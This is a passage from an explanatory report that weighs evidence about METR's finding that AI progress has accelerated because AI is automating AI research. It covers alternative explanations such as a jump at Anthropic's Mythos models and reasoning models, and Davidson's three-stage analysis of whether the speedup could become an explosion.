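The acceleration might partly reflect one unusually capable family of models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, the AI-driven speedup would be about 1.5.

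A jump without later acceleration fits the data less well. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's released models can defensibly be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models no longer fit that reading. METR also argued against a jump alone, and dprkay accepted this. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much faster progress has become.

If the jump came from the rumoured pretraining overhang that Halstead mentioned in August, companies can't repeat it, because they can use up the overhang only once. A forecast that extends the past year's pace, such as the research taste extrapolation, would then be too early.

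AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The shift to these models began in 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes much of it. The finding therefore doesn't account for METR's result, but it shows that a faster trend alone doesn't establish that AI is automating research.

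METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Mowshowitz believed that Anthropic had allowed METR to publish only part of the evidence, and that the unpublished evidence was stronger. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

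METR was unsure how closely faster progress on AECI's benchmarks tracks progress in broader, real-world abilities. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and they are becoming saturated, which makes further gains harder to measure.

### Shorter timelines without an explosion

Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Davidson thought METR's findings were strong evidence that AI would soon automate its own research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. He separated the feedback loop into three stages.

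At the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson changed his views most about this stage, because a moderate rise in ECI had produced a large increase in labour.

At the next stage, the extra labour has to increase total research effort. Davidson changed his view of this step only a little, because compute could still become a bottleneck later and some of the best algorithms may work only at larger training scales. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which was some evidence against the second problem.

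The last stage is how much extra research effort improves AI. Some recent progress came from opportunities such as reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find. Davidson took this as a sign that research effort yields slightly more than he had thought. He argued that people who doubt that AI caused the recent acceleration should raise their estimate of this yield more, because they need another explanation for the faster progress.

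Davidson was less confident in an explosion than he thought the AI Futures Project was. Without one, he still expected a two- to threefold speedup, and he thought even that was more than society could handle.
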